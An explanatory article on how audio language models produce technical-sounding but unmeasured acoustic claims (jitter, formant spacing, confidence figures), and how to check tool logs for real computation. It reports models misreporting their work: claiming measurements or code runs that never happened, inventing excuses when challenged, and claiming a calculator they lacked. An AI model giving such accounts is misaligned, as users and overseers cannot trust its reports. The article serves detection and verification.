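# Fabricated signal-processing detail in language model outputs: how to tell whether anything was measured

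## What the acoustic terms measure and how a model takes in sound

An audio language model takes both sound and text as input and answers in text. People use these models to transcribe speech and to ask how old or tired a speaker is, or whether a recording is genuine. The answers often use terms from signal processing, the branch of engineering that extracts quantities from recorded signals. Rosehill (2026), in *Audio Understanding Experiment*, gave Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite a 21-minute recording of his own voice and asked many questions about it, including whether it was a deepfake. The model answered "authentic", at 98% confidence, and cited "jitter in high-frequency regions" but gave no jitter value.

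Jitter has an exact definition, and free software computes it in seconds. The answer reads as though someone had run that software. A *measurement claim* is a statement that reads as the result of measuring the recording, whether or not it includes a number. If no person or program measured the recording, the claim is *fabricated detail* ("fabricated" doesn't imply intent to deceive). Fabricated detail can look identical to a real measurement. Telling them apart takes some knowledge of what the terms mean to people who measure recordings, and of what reaches a model when someone uploads a sound file.

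### Waveform, sampling rate, spectrum

Sound is a rapid variation in air pressure. A microphone turns this variation into a voltage, and the graph of that voltage over time is the *waveform*. Physicists give the pressure in pascals, but an audio file usually keeps only the waveform's height relative to the loudest value the format allows. A digital recording stores that height at regular instants, and the number of instants per second is the *sampling rate*, in hertz (Hz) or thousands of hertz (kHz). The sampling rate limits the frequencies a file can contain. Boersma (1993) explains in *Accurate short-term analysis of the fundamental frequency and the harmonics-to-noise ratio* that sampling loses nothing if the rate is at least twice the highest frequency in the sound. The phone in the deepfake example recorded at 44.1 kHz, but *Evaluating Audio Understanding in Multimodal AI* (Rosehill,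 2026) lists a 24 kHz copy as the file under test, so that file holds nothing above 12 kHz.

A *spectrum* shows how much energy a stretch of sound has at each frequency. Frequency is measured in hertz and energy usually in decibels (dB), a logarithmic scale on which every increase of 10 dB means ten times the power. To compute a spectrum, a program cuts out a short piece of the waveform, called a window, fades it in and out at the edges, and applies a Fourier transform, which breaks it into sine waves. Anikin, Barreda and Reby (2023), in *A practical guide to calculating vocal tract length and scale-invariant formant patterns*, describe the usual window length in phonetics as 5 or 10 milliseconds, which follows fast movements of the mouth but blurs fine detail in frequency. Longer windows show that detail but blur the movements. Spectral analysis therefore requires choosing settings, and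 anyone who has carried one out can state the window length. A *spectrogram* is a row of spectra, one for each successive slice of time.

### What the vocal folds contribute

In vowels and other voiced sounds, the vocal folds open and close at a fairly regular rate. The length of one cycle is the period, T₀, and the *fundamental frequency*, in hertz, is F0 = 1/T₀. Listeners hear F0 as pitch. At 110 Hz, an ordinary value for a man, the period is 9.1 ms.

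Boersma's method for finding pitch, which he built into the speech-analysis program Praat, compares the sound with a delayed copy of itself. The program takes a window long enough for three periods of the lowest pitch the user wants to detect (40 ms for a floor of 75 Hz), slides a copy along it, and takes the delay at which the two match best as the period. The best match can fall at the wrong delay. In Boersma's example, the sound has a fundamental of 140 Hz and a strong resonance at 280 Hz, and the best match in the windowed segment is at 3.57 ms, which would put the pitch an octave too high. Dividing out the effect of the window moves the peak to the correct 7.14 ms. The program repeats the search every 10 ms by default, keeps several candidates each time, and then chooses a sequence of them that avoids sudden jumps in pitch.

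No larynx is perfectly regular, and *jitter* is the measure of how much the length of the cycle wobbles from one cycle to the next. Praat's *PointProcess* (2022), the manual page for the command, defines the commonest version, local jitter, as the mean absolute difference between consecutive periods divided by the mean period. For N periods T₁ to T_N:

jitter = [ (|T₂ − T₁| + |T₃ − T₂| + … + |T_N − T_N₋₁|) / (N − 1) ] ÷ [ (T₁ + T₂ + … + T_N) / N ]

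If four consecutive cycles last 9.0, 9.2, 9.1 and 9.1 ms, the differences between neighbours are 0.2, 0.1 and 0 ms, which average 0.1 ms. Dividing that by the mean period of 9.1 ms gives a jitter of 1.1%. A tenth of a millisecond is only about two and a half samples at 24 kHz, so the instrument has to interpolate between samples to time each cycle precisely enough. It also needs rules for what counts as a cycle. Praat leaves out periods that are shorter or longer than set limits, and neighbours whose lengths differ by too large a factor, because these are more likely to be mistakes or breaks in the voice than jitter.

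According to Praat's *Voice 2. Jitter*, people normally measure jitter only on long sustained vowels, because speakers change pitch on purpose in running speech and some of that change would be counted as jitter. Jitter also has five versions. Local jitter compares each period with the one before it, a second version compares it with the average of itself and its two neighbours, a third uses the average of five periods, and so on. In MDVP, another voice-analysis program, the thresholds for a possibly disordered voice are 1.040% for the first, 0.680% for the second and 0.840% for the third. (Praat's manual adds that the correct values are probably lower, because noise affected the measurements behind them.) A "jitter of 0.9%", reported without naming the version, is therefore below the first threshold but above the other two. None of the five definitions involves a frequency band, so it is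 hard to see what Praat measurement "jitter in high-frequency regions" could refer to.

*Shimmer* is the same idea applied to loudness. Praat's *Voice 3. Shimmer* (2003) defines local shimmer as the average absolute difference in amplitude between consecutive cycles, divided by the mean amplitude and expressed as a percentage. A second version gives the change in decibels. MDVP's thresholds are 3.810% and 0.350 dB. Neither jitter nor shimmer is specific to one cause. Aalto University's *Jitter and shimmer* lists smoking, alcohol, loudness, language and gender among the things that can affect them.

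The *harmonics-to-noise ratio* (HNR) compares the part of the sound that repeats from cycle to cycle with the part that does not, such as breath. It comes out of the same matching procedure as F0. If r is the height of the best match, on a scale where 1 means a perfect repeat, then r is the share of the power that is periodic, and

HNR = 10 · log₁₀( r / (1 − r) ), in decibels.

The harmonics-to-noise ratio is 20 dB when 99% of the energy is in the periodic part, and 0 dB when the energy is split evenly between the periodic part and noise. According to Praat (2003), a healthy speaker can produce about 20 dB on a sustained "ah" or "ee" and about 40 dB on "oo", while a hoarse speaker's "ah" is much lower than 20 dB. The ratio therefore depends on the vowel as well as the voice.

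The *signal-to-noise ratio* (SNR), also in decibels, is a more general measure that compares the power of the wanted sound with the power of everything else. Someone has to decide what counts as noise, often by measuring a pause in speech. HNR and SNR are equal for a steady vowel, which can be treated as periodic, as Boersma (2002) points out in *Voice 4. Additive noise*. In an ordinary recording they differ. For example, a breathy voice in a silent studio has a low HNR and a high SNR.

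### Formants and their spacing

The vocal folds produce a buzz, and the throat and mouth shape it. Air in the vocal tract resonates at certain frequencies, and each resonance, or *formant*, appears as a peak in the spectrum of speech. Phoneticians measure formants in hertz and number them F1, F2, F3 and so on, starting from the lowest. The positions of F1 and F2 largely determine which vowel a listener hears. F0 depends on the vocal folds and is not a formant, despite its name, so a speaker can change pitch while holding a vowel.

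The standard way to find formants is linear predictive coding, which Anikin and colleagues explain as a model that predicts the signal from its recent past. Sound bouncing back and forth in the vocal tract makes the waveform partly repeat itself, and the delays between repeats reveal the resonances. Praat's *Sound*, the manual page for the formant command, lists the steps: resample the recording, boost the high frequencies, take windows of, say, 25 ms, and fit about five formants to each, below a ceiling that the user sets to suit the speaker. Typical ceilings are 5000 Hz for a man, 5500 Hz for a woman and 8000 Hz for a young child. If the ceiling is too high, the program can report a single formant near 500 Hz in an "oo" that has two, at 300 and 600 Hz. The method also tends to mistake multiples of F0 for formants when the voice is high, and Anikin and colleagues still consider checking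 by hand the most reliable remedy.

*Formant spacing* is the average distance in hertz between neighbouring formants, and people care about it because it depends on the length of the vocal tract. The simplest model treats the tract as a uniform tube, closed at the vocal folds and open at the lips. A tube of length L resonates at

Fₙ = (2n − 1)c / 4L

where c is the speed of sound and n the number of the formant. Neighbouring formants then lie c/2L apart. NCVS's *The Source-Filter Theory of Vowels* works through the case of an average man, with c = 350 m/s and L = 17.5 cm: the formants fall at 500, 1500 and 2500 Hz, so the spacing is 1000 Hz. Turned round, the formula gives length from spacing, L = c / (2 × spacing), and a tract 10% longer brings the formants about 10% lower and closer together.

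Real mouths are not uniform tubes, so the tube model's estimate of tract length changes with the vowel. In the example data used by Anikin and colleagues, one woman has formants at 931, 1348, 2698 and 4540 Hz in "cot" and at 752, 1101, 2616 and 3732 Hz in "hawed". Fitting the model to each word by the regression method they recommend gives a tract of 14.6 cm for "cot" and 17.0 cm for "hawed". Some of that difference is real, since rounding the lips lengthens the tract, but any conclusion about a person's size should rest on several vowels and at least three or four formants. Methods of estimating tract length also vary. Chen, Togneri and colleagues (2021), in *Acoustic Characterization and Machine Prediction of Perceived Masculinity and Femininity in Adults*, computed 23 acoustic measures for each of 225 speakers, including six different estimates of vocal tract length.

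### From sound to text in an audio language model

An audio language model does not routinely run any of these procedures on a recording, except for computing the spectrum. (Some models can call an outside program such as Praat, and that call should leave a record.) Usually, software first cuts the waveform into short overlapping frames and computes a spectrum for each, which makes a spectrogram. An *encoder*, a neural network already trained on speech and other audio, converts the frames into a sequence of vectors, which are long lists of numbers. No entry in a vector has a label such as "F0" or "jitter". An *adapter* then shortens the sequence and converts it into a form that a language model can take in alongside words. The language model itself, the *decoder*, writes the answer a piece at a time.

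*Step-Audio-R1 Technical Report* (StepFun-Audio Team, 2025) describes one such model, whose encoder produces 25 vectors a second. An adapter halves that to 12.5, so each vector that reaches the decoder covers 80 ms of sound. For a voice at 110 Hz, that is about nine cycles of the vocal folds. Jitter compares each cycle with the next, and Praat lists every cycle separately, whereas the decoder receives one vector for all nine. A vector can hold many numbers, so the coarse rate does not by itself prove that the information about individual cycles is lost, but any that remains must be inside the vector. The team also kept the encoder fixed while training the rest of the model, so that training could not change what the encoder drops.

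The decoder of Step-Audio-R1 produces only text, first a passage of reasoning and then the reply. It generates both one piece at a time. For each piece, it assigns probabilities to the possible options, given the prompt, the audio vectors and everything written so far, and one is selected. It generates a figure such as "1.1%" in the same way as any other text.

An instrument such as Praat computes a value by a fixed procedure, so the same samples and settings give the same number, and a second person can repeat the run and find any mistake. The number can still be wrong, as the formant example showed. A model generates words, which the signal may or may not inform. The audio vectors can make a correct description more likely, and for some properties of a voice they clearly do. But the network can produce the word "jitter" without finding the periods and subtracting one from the next.

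An audio model can take in information about a speaker's voice and lose most of it before producing an answer. *Do Audio LLMs HEAR Pain?* (Li, Dong and Vesal, 2026) tested seven audio language models on recordings of people who read neutral sentences aloud, many of them with a hand in ice-cold water, and who also spoke a rating of their pain. When the words included the rating, the models separated pain from no pain with 89% to nearly 100% balanced accuracy (the average of the success rates on the two classes, so that guessing scores 50%). On the neutral sentences, where only the voice could indicate pain, all seven scored between 48% and 50%. Yet small classifiers that Li and colleagues trained on the internal vectors of one of the models, Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, reached 74% from the first block of the encoder. Accuracy then declined through the encoder and the language model, and the information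 about the voice had mostly faded by the point where the model generates its words.

In the same experiment, OpenAI's gpt-realtime answered "pain" for 6% of the no-pain sentences when it had only the transcript, and for 85% when it had the audio. The audio clearly changed the answers but didn't improve them. A model's output depending on the recording is therefore weaker evidence of measurement than it seems, because a measurement has to depend on the right quantity in the right way.

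A text-only model that receives a transcript is the simplest case. A transcript records words, perhaps with times and speaker names. It contains no waveform, so the model has no signal from which to measure periods or a spectrum. If its answer includes a jitter value, that value did not come from the recording unless someone had already measured it and put it in the prompt.

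## Where technical detail comes from when nothing was measured

When a model receives an audio file, a technical-sounding answer could be based on the signal, on the speaker's words, or on nothing in the recording. Rosehill's experiment shows how hard these cases are to tell apart, because he asked one model many different questions about one file and published the file along with the answers.

### One voice and 49 questions

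On 26 March 2026, Rosehill recorded himself talking without a script for 20 minutes and 54 seconds. He had slept badly and paced an untreated room while talking about voice cloning, the news and his own life. He drafted 137 prompts and ran 49 of them on Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, each as a separate request with the whole recording attached.

Some of the answers were good. The model identified Rosehill's accent as Irish whenever a prompt touched on it, placed it in Cork and detected the influence of his years abroad. One answer discussed his vowel in words like "goat", his r sounds and the melody of his sentences. The model may have inferred some of this from his words, and once it has identified an accent as Irish, it can list textbook features without hearing them. Rosehill still counts speaker analysis as the strongest category. He found the audio-engineering advice the most useful output.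 It was a complete list of settings: a cut below 80–100 Hz, a reduction at 250 Hz, a boost at 3–5 kHz, softer "s" sounds, 3:1 compression and a peak limit of −1.0 dB. The model declined to guess the weather outside.

Other answers came from what the speaker said. The model located him in Jerusalem and got his age right. In the recording, he says that he lives in Jerusalem and that he is 36, then corrects his age to 37. When another prompt warned the model that the speaker had instructions to lie about his age, it cited the same slip of the tongue and treated it as honest confusion.

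The model gave the speaker's height as 178 cm, citing "formant spacing", and the room's size as 10 by 10 by 8 feet. It also judged the recording authentic with 98% confidence, citing "jitter in high-frequency regions". Rosehill noticed that 178 cm is also about the average height for men, and he couldn't tell whether the model had "performed real signal processing or generated technically-flavoured prose".

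These outputs call for different checks, so it helps to sort them first.

| Kind of statement | Example | What should exist if it is sound |
|---|---|---|
| Numeric measurement claim | 178 cm tall; a room of 10 × 10 × 8 feet | Measured values, and a formula that leads from them to the answer |
| Measurement claim without a number | "jitter in high-frequency regions"; "formant spacing" | A computed value, with its settings |
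| Transcript inference | Jerusalem or age 37, if presented as heard in the voice | The words alone |
| General knowledge | Equaliser and compressor settings | Nothing from this recording |
| Confidence figure | 98% | A record of how often such verdicts prove right |

The height claim belongs in both of the first two rows. It gives a height without the formant spacing that is supposed to support it. Anyone who had calculated height from formants would have at least a spacing in hertz, and probably a vocal tract length in centimetres, and could state them for anyone with the file to recompute. The room claim has a similar gap. Echo depends on the size of a room and on how much sound its surfaces absorb, so one impression of echo isn't enough to determine three dimensions. Eight feet is a standard ceiling height in American houses, which suggests that the figure is a default.

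The equaliser settings contain more numbers than any of the other answers, but none of them is presented as a measurement. They are instructions, much like those a beginner's guide would give for any male voice, and they can be good advice even if nobody measured anything. The answer would have needed a measurement only if it had included a claim about this recording, such as that it has too much energy at 250 Hz.

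### Jitter at high frequencies, and 98%

The jitter phrase supports the most serious verdict. The standard measure of jitter has no frequency band, and filtering the recording to keep only the high frequencies wouldn't give it one, because all the harmonics of the voice repeat in step with the vibration of the same vocal folds.

The claim about jitter could charitably be read in two ways. It could refer to a wobble in the voice's pitch, which moves the upper harmonics by more hertz than the lower ones. In a voice at 110 Hz, a 1% change shifts the fundamental by 1.1 Hz and the thirtieth harmonic, at 3300 Hz, by 33 Hz, so an unsteady voice looks more smeared towards the top of a spectrogram. Audio engineers also use "jitter" for timing errors in the clock of a digital converter. These distort high frequencies more, but they would come from the phone rather than the voice. Either reading would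 need a value or at least a picture to support it, and neither would settle whether the recording is genuine.

The 98% is meaningful only if about 98 of every 100 verdicts given with that figure are right, and one genuine recording can't show this. All three of Rosehill's forensic prompts correctly returned nothing suspicious, but a model that always answers "authentic" would have done just as well. *ICLAD* (Chou, Zhu and Koppisetti, 2026) found that audio language models with no preparation for the task tend to put every clip in the same class. Its main model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, leaned towards "real".

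This is weak evidence because it covers only one speaker and one small model, with no fake recordings. Rosehill also reports that the 49 answers never contradicted each other, but this offers only limited reassurance because every request contained the same file, so the same words and default guesses were available each time.

A larger test supports his suspicion. In *SEAR*, Wan, Qin and colleagues (2026) tested six models on 2,000 recordings from each of four collections. One appears to be Rosehill's, though they print its name as "Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lit". They computed 35 acoustic features for each recording, such as the share of energy at high frequencies, and had the models pick the measured value of a given feature from a list. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time. The Gemini model was right between 13% and 16% of the time, so a bias unrelated to the measurement probably affected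 its choices. Yet the wording of its rationales was slightly closer to the reference rationales than that of the other five models. These results make it unlikely that the model's jitter claim was based on a measurement, though they don't rule it out.

### Sources of an unmeasured statement

When nothing was measured, the easiest source of technical detail to recognise is the transcript, because someone who had only read the words could reach the same conclusion. The model doesn't need a written transcript, since it can recognise the words in the audio.

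StepFun's *Step-Audio-R1 Technical Report* showcases the model's audio reasoning with a question about whether a speaker is on a train, in a church, at a concert or by a busy street. In its reasoning, the model writes that it can't listen to the clip and has only a transcript. It chooses the street, citing the speech's subject, government, and the speaker's mention of "citizens", who are people in a city. Its reply nevertheless describes the background sound as "subtle but consistent". Anyone who saw only the reply would take this for a report of what is audible. A direct test of whether the answer depends on the words is to change them while keeping the voice and background the same.

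A population average is harder to catch because it is plausible and often nearly right. If Rosehill is of average height, a perfect instrument would also give 178 cm, so one speaker isn't enough to tell a measurement from a default. The evidence for an average is the same figure given for speakers whose true values differ. In *AcoustiClaim*, Lin, Zhai and colleagues (2026) asked five systems for ten acoustic quantities and found that most of the stated values were no better than a constant guess. One closed model's pitch readings were the partial exception.

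Numbers can also come from the prompt. People often include an example of the format they want, and a model can return the example. Chou and colleagues found that Audio Flamingo 3, an open model, sometimes filled its verdict field with "real | fake", a placeholder copied from their instructions. But a figure from the prompt isn't necessarily fabricated. *Audio Language Model for Deepfake Detection Grounded in Acoustic Chain-of-Thought* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2026) puts descriptions of low-level acoustic features into the prompt as text, so that the model has them before it reasons. If a program computed those features, a model that repeats them is reporting a measurement. The reader therefore needs to see the whole prompt, including any instructions that an application adds without showing them.

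A model can also have a rough impression of the sound and word it as a measurement. The audio vectors carry some information about the voice, so a model may be right that a voice is deep and then write "low fundamental frequency", which sounds like an instrument reading. The impression may be useful, but usually it is right only about whether a value is high or low, any number it includes is round, and it comes with no analysis settings.

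Another showcase in the *Step-Audio-R1 Technical Report* mixes impressions with invention. A user asks the model to appreciate a 28-second clip of a pop song as a professional maestro. The answer gives a tempo of 72 beats per minute, which the model's earlier reasoning attributes to foot-tapping. The tempo may be a fair impression of a slow song. The answer also puts the verse at 45 dB, "whisper-quiet", and the chorus at 78 dB. Those are sound levels in a room, which an ordinary audio file doesn't record, so they can't have been measured from the file. The answer describes a bass drone at 33 Hz as below human hearing, which normally reaches down to about 20 Hz. The model signs the answer as a conductor with 42 years at the Berlin Philharmonic.

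The last source is a stock of phrases that go with each verdict, such as "unnatural high-frequency artifacts" for "fake" and "a smooth and natural spectrum" for "real". These phrases would fit almost any recording and rarely include a time or a value. When Chou and colleagues had a model generate arguments for both sides about the same clip, the same glitch could appear as evidence of synthesis and as evidence of real speech. A reader can test for stock phrases by collecting the rationales for many recordings with the same verdict and seeing whether they differ in any checkable detail.

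### How training teaches the vocabulary

Language models learn from text that includes reports by people who measured something. From these reports alone, a model can learn which words go together and use them without measuring anything. Later training can reinforce this habit, even when developers are trying to make models listen to the audio.

StepFun's team set out to explain why audio models often did worse when they reasoned at length before answering. From individual cases, the *Step-Audio-R1 Technical Report* concludes that the cause is *textual surrogate reasoning*, in which a model reasons from a transcript or caption of the sound instead of from its acoustic properties. For example, a model calls a song melancholy because the lyrics mention sadness, rather than because of the minor key and falling melody. The team traces this to the reasoning examples used in training, most of which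 come from text-only models.

In each round of their remedy, they choose questions that require attention to the sound and have the current model write several chains of reasoning for each. They train the next version on the chains that mention perceptual features, are logically coherent and reach the right answer where there is one. They then use reinforcement learning, where for audio questions a correct answer counts for 0.8 of the reward and the presence of any reasoning counts for the other 0.2.

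None of these steps compares a stated feature with the recording. If a rationale mentions a minor key and ends with the correct answer that the song is sad, it passes even if the song is in a major key. Checking the final answer does discourage false features somewhat, because they should lead to more wrong answers, but only where the answer depends on them.

The team's before-and-after example shows the problem. The model is asked what a speaker's voice reveals about their occupation, and the clip is a remark about "a pretty wide prior for a noise parameter". Before the training, the model writes that it can't hear any audio and uses the technical terms in the transcript to suggest a data scientist, a statistician or a lecturer. After the training, it writes that it needs to listen again carefully, then makes much the same suggestions from the same terms. It also adds that the tone is calm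 and explanatory, the pace is steady and the accent may be American. These details could be true, but the model had already reached much the same conclusion from the transcript without them.

Step-Audio-R1's reported average over five benchmarks is 83.6%, compared with 68.3% for its predecessor, Step-Audio 2, 81.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 85.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Over half of the improvement on Step-Audio 2 comes from Big Bench Audio, a test of multi-step logic, where the score rose from 59.1% to 98.7%. The score rose from 64.3% to 75.9% on MMSU, which tests speech understanding, and fell from 78.0% to 77.7% on MMAU, which tests expert-level audio understanding. These results show that extended reasoning stopped hurting the model, but they are much weaker evidence that its descriptions of the sound are accurate.

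The team also trained the model to stop denying that it can hear. On a test set of 5,000 audio questions, the base model denied it in 6.76% of answers and the final version in 0.02%. The team treats these denials as errors, which is fair, since the model does receive audio. But in the busy street example, the denial was the reader's best clue that the answer came from the words. After this training, readers can infer very little from a missing disclaimer about whether the sound affected the answer.

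In deepfake detection, another model often writes the rationales that the detector learns from. Xie, Guo and colleagues produced about 340,000 this way for *Interpretable All-Type Audio Deepfake Detection with Audio LLMs via Frequency-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026). Their method, FT-GRPO, begins with a captioning model that receives each clip and its correct label ("This is a fake audio"). Its instructions are to describe the frequency content first, "with close attention to the high frequencies", and then the timing. A second model, which receives only the text, shortens the description and flags it if it contradicts the label. It flagged the descriptions of about 8% of the speech clips and 37% of the music clips, even though the captioning model had been given the correct label.

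The detector first learns to imitate the rationales that survived, and then goes through reinforcement learning. A correct verdict earns 1 point, and using the right format earns 0.1. Covering both frequency and time earns another 0.1, but any complete sentence after each heading counts as coverage, whatever it says.

Xie and colleagues print eight of the rationales, covering one real and one fake clip for each of four kinds of audio. All four rationales for the fake clips describe faults in the high frequencies, and none of the eight contains a measured value. A hum counts as evidence that an environmental recording is real, but also that a song is fake. Nothing connects this dataset with Gemini. The phrase "jitter in high-frequency regions" is in the same style, though it was offered as evidence that a recording was genuine.

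The rationales seem to improve the verdicts. When the training data was speech alone, using FT-GRPO instead of training on bare labels raised accuracy on speech from 99.04% to 99.75%, and average accuracy across speech, environmental sound, singing and music from 82.45% to 87.38%. With training on all four kinds, the average rose from 84.95% to 90.10%. Reinforcement learning without the rationales averaged only 82.86% after speech training, and the model's reasoning often became incoherent. But after training on music alone, FT-GRPO lowered accuracy on speech by 23 points. A rationale can help a model reach the right verdict even if some of its sentences are false, perhaps because writing it makes the model use more of the signal. Xie and colleagues concede that some of their annotations may be poor, because current models have a limited understanding of audio.

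Chou and colleagues tried to filter out false descriptions before they reached the prompt. Their system, ICLAD, does not train the language model. Gemini 2.5 Flash first writes evidence that a labelled clip is real and evidence that it is fake, without seeing the label. It is then given the label and reconciles the two, discarding cues that seem ambiguous or absent from the clip. When a new recording looks unfamiliar, the system finds the five real and five fake clips most similar to it and puts them in the prompt with their evidence. A conventional detector handles the other recordings.

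They also had people with audio experience listen to the clips and check the explanations, which few others have done. When the model was only given the label and told to justify it, 18.3% of 120 explanations contained something that wasn't in the recording. With the two-sided method the rate was 10%, but the published votes cover only 30 recordings, so that is about three recordings. The worst result came from the kind of prompt people write when they ask for a full technical breakdown, with a list of attributes to analyse, such as intonation, artifacts, breathing and pacing. About half of those explanations contained hallucinations, because the model would detect one cue and then fabricate matching evidence under the other headings.

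These percentages probably understate the problem for measurement claims. For the two-sided method, listeners were told to count a hallucination only if the explanation described an audible event that was demonstrably absent, such as a breath that isn't in the recording. Most false claims about jitter wouldn't count, because nobody can hear whether the jitter is 0.9% or 1.1%.

Chou and colleagues score the verdicts by macro F1, which averages a combined score for precision and recall over the two classes. On SpoofCeleb, a collection of celebrity speech from outside the studio, ICLAD scored 0.665 and the conventional detector 0.334. The detector's accuracy there was 50%. A system that puts nearly everything in one class would score about the same on a balanced test, so ICLAD doubled a very low score. ICLAD also did better on two other collections of everyday recordings, but worse on two collections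 of scripted speech (0.822 against the detector's 0.866, and 0.593 against 0.798).

Training text can come from measurements instead of a model's description. *VeriSpoof* (Xiao and Dang, 2026) uses a program to measure properties such as the signal-to-noise ratio and the speech level on the exact stretch of waveform that the model receives, and builds the training statements from the results. A model trained this way can still get a value wrong, but it learned the vocabulary from sentences that were true of the sound.

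### Fabrication and related concepts

A fabricated detail can be true. If Rosehill is 178 cm tall, the model's figure is correct, but it is still fabricated if nothing measured his formants.

In an honest error, someone ran a procedure and it gave the wrong value, as when a pitch tracker reports a voice an octave too high. An investigator can inspect the settings and repeat the run to find and correct the mistake. A fabricated value has no run to inspect, and asking the model to check it may only produce another fabricated value.

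*Hallucination* is the usual word for content that the input doesn't support, such as invented quotations, breaths that aren't in the recording, and false readings. It mostly concerns whether a statement is true of the recording, while fabrication concerns how the statement was produced. An invented measurement that is also wrong is both.

After-the-fact rationalisation means writing evidence to fit a verdict that already exists. Xiao and Dang point out that a model can decide from the audio and write a matching rationale alongside, and that this explanation may be correct yet have nothing to do with the decision. A jitter value could therefore have been measured in Praat and still have played no part in the decision. When a captioning model has to explain a label it has already been given, its training text is rationalisation from the start.

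In *On Bullshit*, the philosopher Harry Frankfurt uses "bullshit" for talk by someone who doesn't care whether it is true, unlike a liar, who has to keep track of the truth in order to hide it. The description fits a phrase like "jitter in high-frequency regions" quite well, but it is a claim about the speaker's attitude, and it is unclear whether a language model has one. It is easier to apply to the training, because FT-GRPO gives the same reward for covering frequency and time whether or not the sentences are true.

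Calling a detail fabricated means claiming that no computation produced it. The wording of Rosehill's outputs can make this likely but can't prove it.

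## Checking whether a computation was run

When a language model uses Praat to measure jitter, the model only writes a request in a fixed format, known as a *tool call*. The software around the model runs the program, known as a *tool*, on the file and adds the result to the model's input. The model then writes its answer. The software can log both the call and the result. The log is the place to start because, unlike the wording of the answer, it can often show within a minute whether the measurement was run.

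### Reading the log

The first step is to check which tools the system had. Developers who use an API normally list the available tools in each request, and a consumer application's documentation usually lists them too. At least one tool must be able to compute the reported quantity. For example, a Python environment can measure jitter if it has the audio file and a suitable library, but web search can't. If the system had no such tool, a claim to have run an analysis is false and no further check is needed.

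If the model had a suitable tool, readers can check the software's log for a call to it. A call that appears only in the reply text is not evidence that anything ran, because a model can write a convincing command and result by itself. Programming interfaces normally return real calls separately from the reply text, and many chat applications show the code in an expandable panel. The call must also have finished. If it crashed or timed out, it returned no value, and any figure in the answer came from somewhere else.

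The tool must also have received this recording. A matching file name is weak evidence, since two files can share a name. A matching *hash*, a short code computed from a file's contents, is much stronger evidence because in practice any change to the file changes the hash. The log should also show which part of the recording the tool measured, because two seconds of a steady vowel and twenty minutes of talking give different values.

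Then compare the figure in the answer with the figure that the tool returned, allowing for rounding and units. Here is an invented log that passes:

```
INVENTED EXAMPLE 1
file uploaded   vowel.wav    3.2 s   24000 Hz   hash 7c1e04a9
tool call       local_jitter(vowel.wav, 0.5 s to 2.5 s, pitch 75-300 Hz)
file opened     vowel.wav    hash 7c1e04a9
tool result     0.0112
reply text      "Local jitter is 1.1%."
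```

And here is an invented log that fails:

```
INVENTED EXAMPLE 2
file uploaded   vowel.wav    3.2 s   24000 Hz   hash 7c1e04a9
tool call       local_jitter(vowel.wav, 0.5 s to 2.5 s, pitch 75-300 Hz)
tool result     error: file not found
tool call       local_jitter(sample.wav, 0.5 s to 2.5 s, pitch 75-300 Hz)
file opened     sample.wav   hash 03b5f2d8
tool result     0.0087
reply text      "Local jitter is 0.9%."
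```

In the failing log, a program ran and returned 0.0087, which the reply correctly rounds to 0.9%. But the value came from a different file, perhaps a demonstration clip included with the software. Anyone who only compared the reply with the last result would miss the error. The simplest failure is easier to spot because the log has nothing between the upload and the reply.

Readers often can't see a log, either because they have only the text of an answer, pasted into an email or a report, or because the application hides its tool calls. A missing log leaves open whether the detail was fabricated, and the person who presents the figure should produce the record of the computation.

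### Why the model's own account isn't enough

Asking the model how it got the number is not a substitute for these checks. In April 2025 Transluce, a non-profit lab that studies AI systems, published *Investigating truthfulness in a pre-release o3 model*, about an OpenAI reasoning model. Transluce's staff talked to the model and also had AI agents ask it to do a task and then explain how it had done it. They used software to search the transcripts for claims about actions the model couldn't have taken.

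The tested version had no tool for running code, yet it often claimed to have run some. In 71 transcripts, it claimed to have run code on its own computer, outside ChatGPT, and copied the results into the answer. In one conversation, a user asked for a large random prime number, and the model gave a number and described a program it claimed to have tested it with. The number wasn't prime. When the user pointed this out, the model blamed a copying mistake. The user then asked for the real prime, and the model said it was lost because the Python session had closed.

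These excuses are plausible because people do paste the wrong number and close the wrong window. They would sound just as natural from someone who had run the program. The follow-up questions therefore added detail to the story without making it easier to check.

The 71 transcripts can't be turned into a rate for ordinary use, because the agents' job was to draw out claims of this kind. The released o3, which OpenAI has since retired, also differed from the tested version in an important way. OpenAI's system card for o3 and o4-mini describes models that can use Python to analyse data while they reason, so "I ran this in Python" might have been true when the released model wrote it. A reader can tell whether it was true only by checking the list of tools and the log.

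One of Transluce's proposed explanations applies to other reasoning models as well as o3. These models write long hidden reasoning before they answer, and the software discards it before the next question. A model asked "how did you get that?" may therefore have no record of what it did. It writes a plausible continuation of the conversation so far, which includes its own claim.

A model can also describe a measurement in its reasoning, before anyone has challenged it. In *SonicBench*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked the audio language model MiMo-Audio whether a clip was longer than 2.4 seconds. With reasoning switched on, the model wrote that "by listening and timing" it could determine that the clip lasted about 2.5 seconds. It answered that the clip was longer than 2.4 seconds, but the clip was 2.4 seconds or less.

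Duration is about the easiest property of a recording to compute, since it is the number of samples divided by the sampling rate. At 24 kHz, 57,600 samples last 2.4 seconds. The printed transcript contains no such division and no tool call. Sun and colleagues interpret the case as a misperception followed by sound logic, which may be right. But MiMo-Audio gave the same wrong answer with reasoning switched off, and 2.5 is a round number just above the 2.4 in the question, so the model may have based its figure more on the question than on the clip. Under either interpretation, the phrase about timing is not evidence that the model measured the clip's duration.

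### Looking inside a model for the calculation

For *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (March 2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic looked for claimed calculations in the internal activity of Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller models. Individual neurons are hard to interpret because each is involved in many unrelated functions, so the researchers trained a substitute for part of the network, built from 30 million *features*. Only a few features are active at once, and many correspond to something a person can name, such as Texas or the intention to name a capital city.

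For a given prompt, the researchers traced which active features strengthened or weakened which others, up to the word the model produced. The resulting diagram is called an *attribution graph*. For the prompt "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the graph runs from Dallas to Texas to Austin. Because the graph describes the substitute model, the researchers then tested it on the original. When they suppressed the Texas features and activated those for California, Claude answered Sacramento.

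Researchers used the method on two arithmetic problems. In the first, Claude wrote out steps for finding the square root of 0.64, and the graph showed it taking the square root of 64, as those steps implied. The second required the cosine of 23423, which the model can't work out directly. Claude claimed to have used a calculator, but it had none, and the graph showed no sign of a real calculation, only what looked like a guess.

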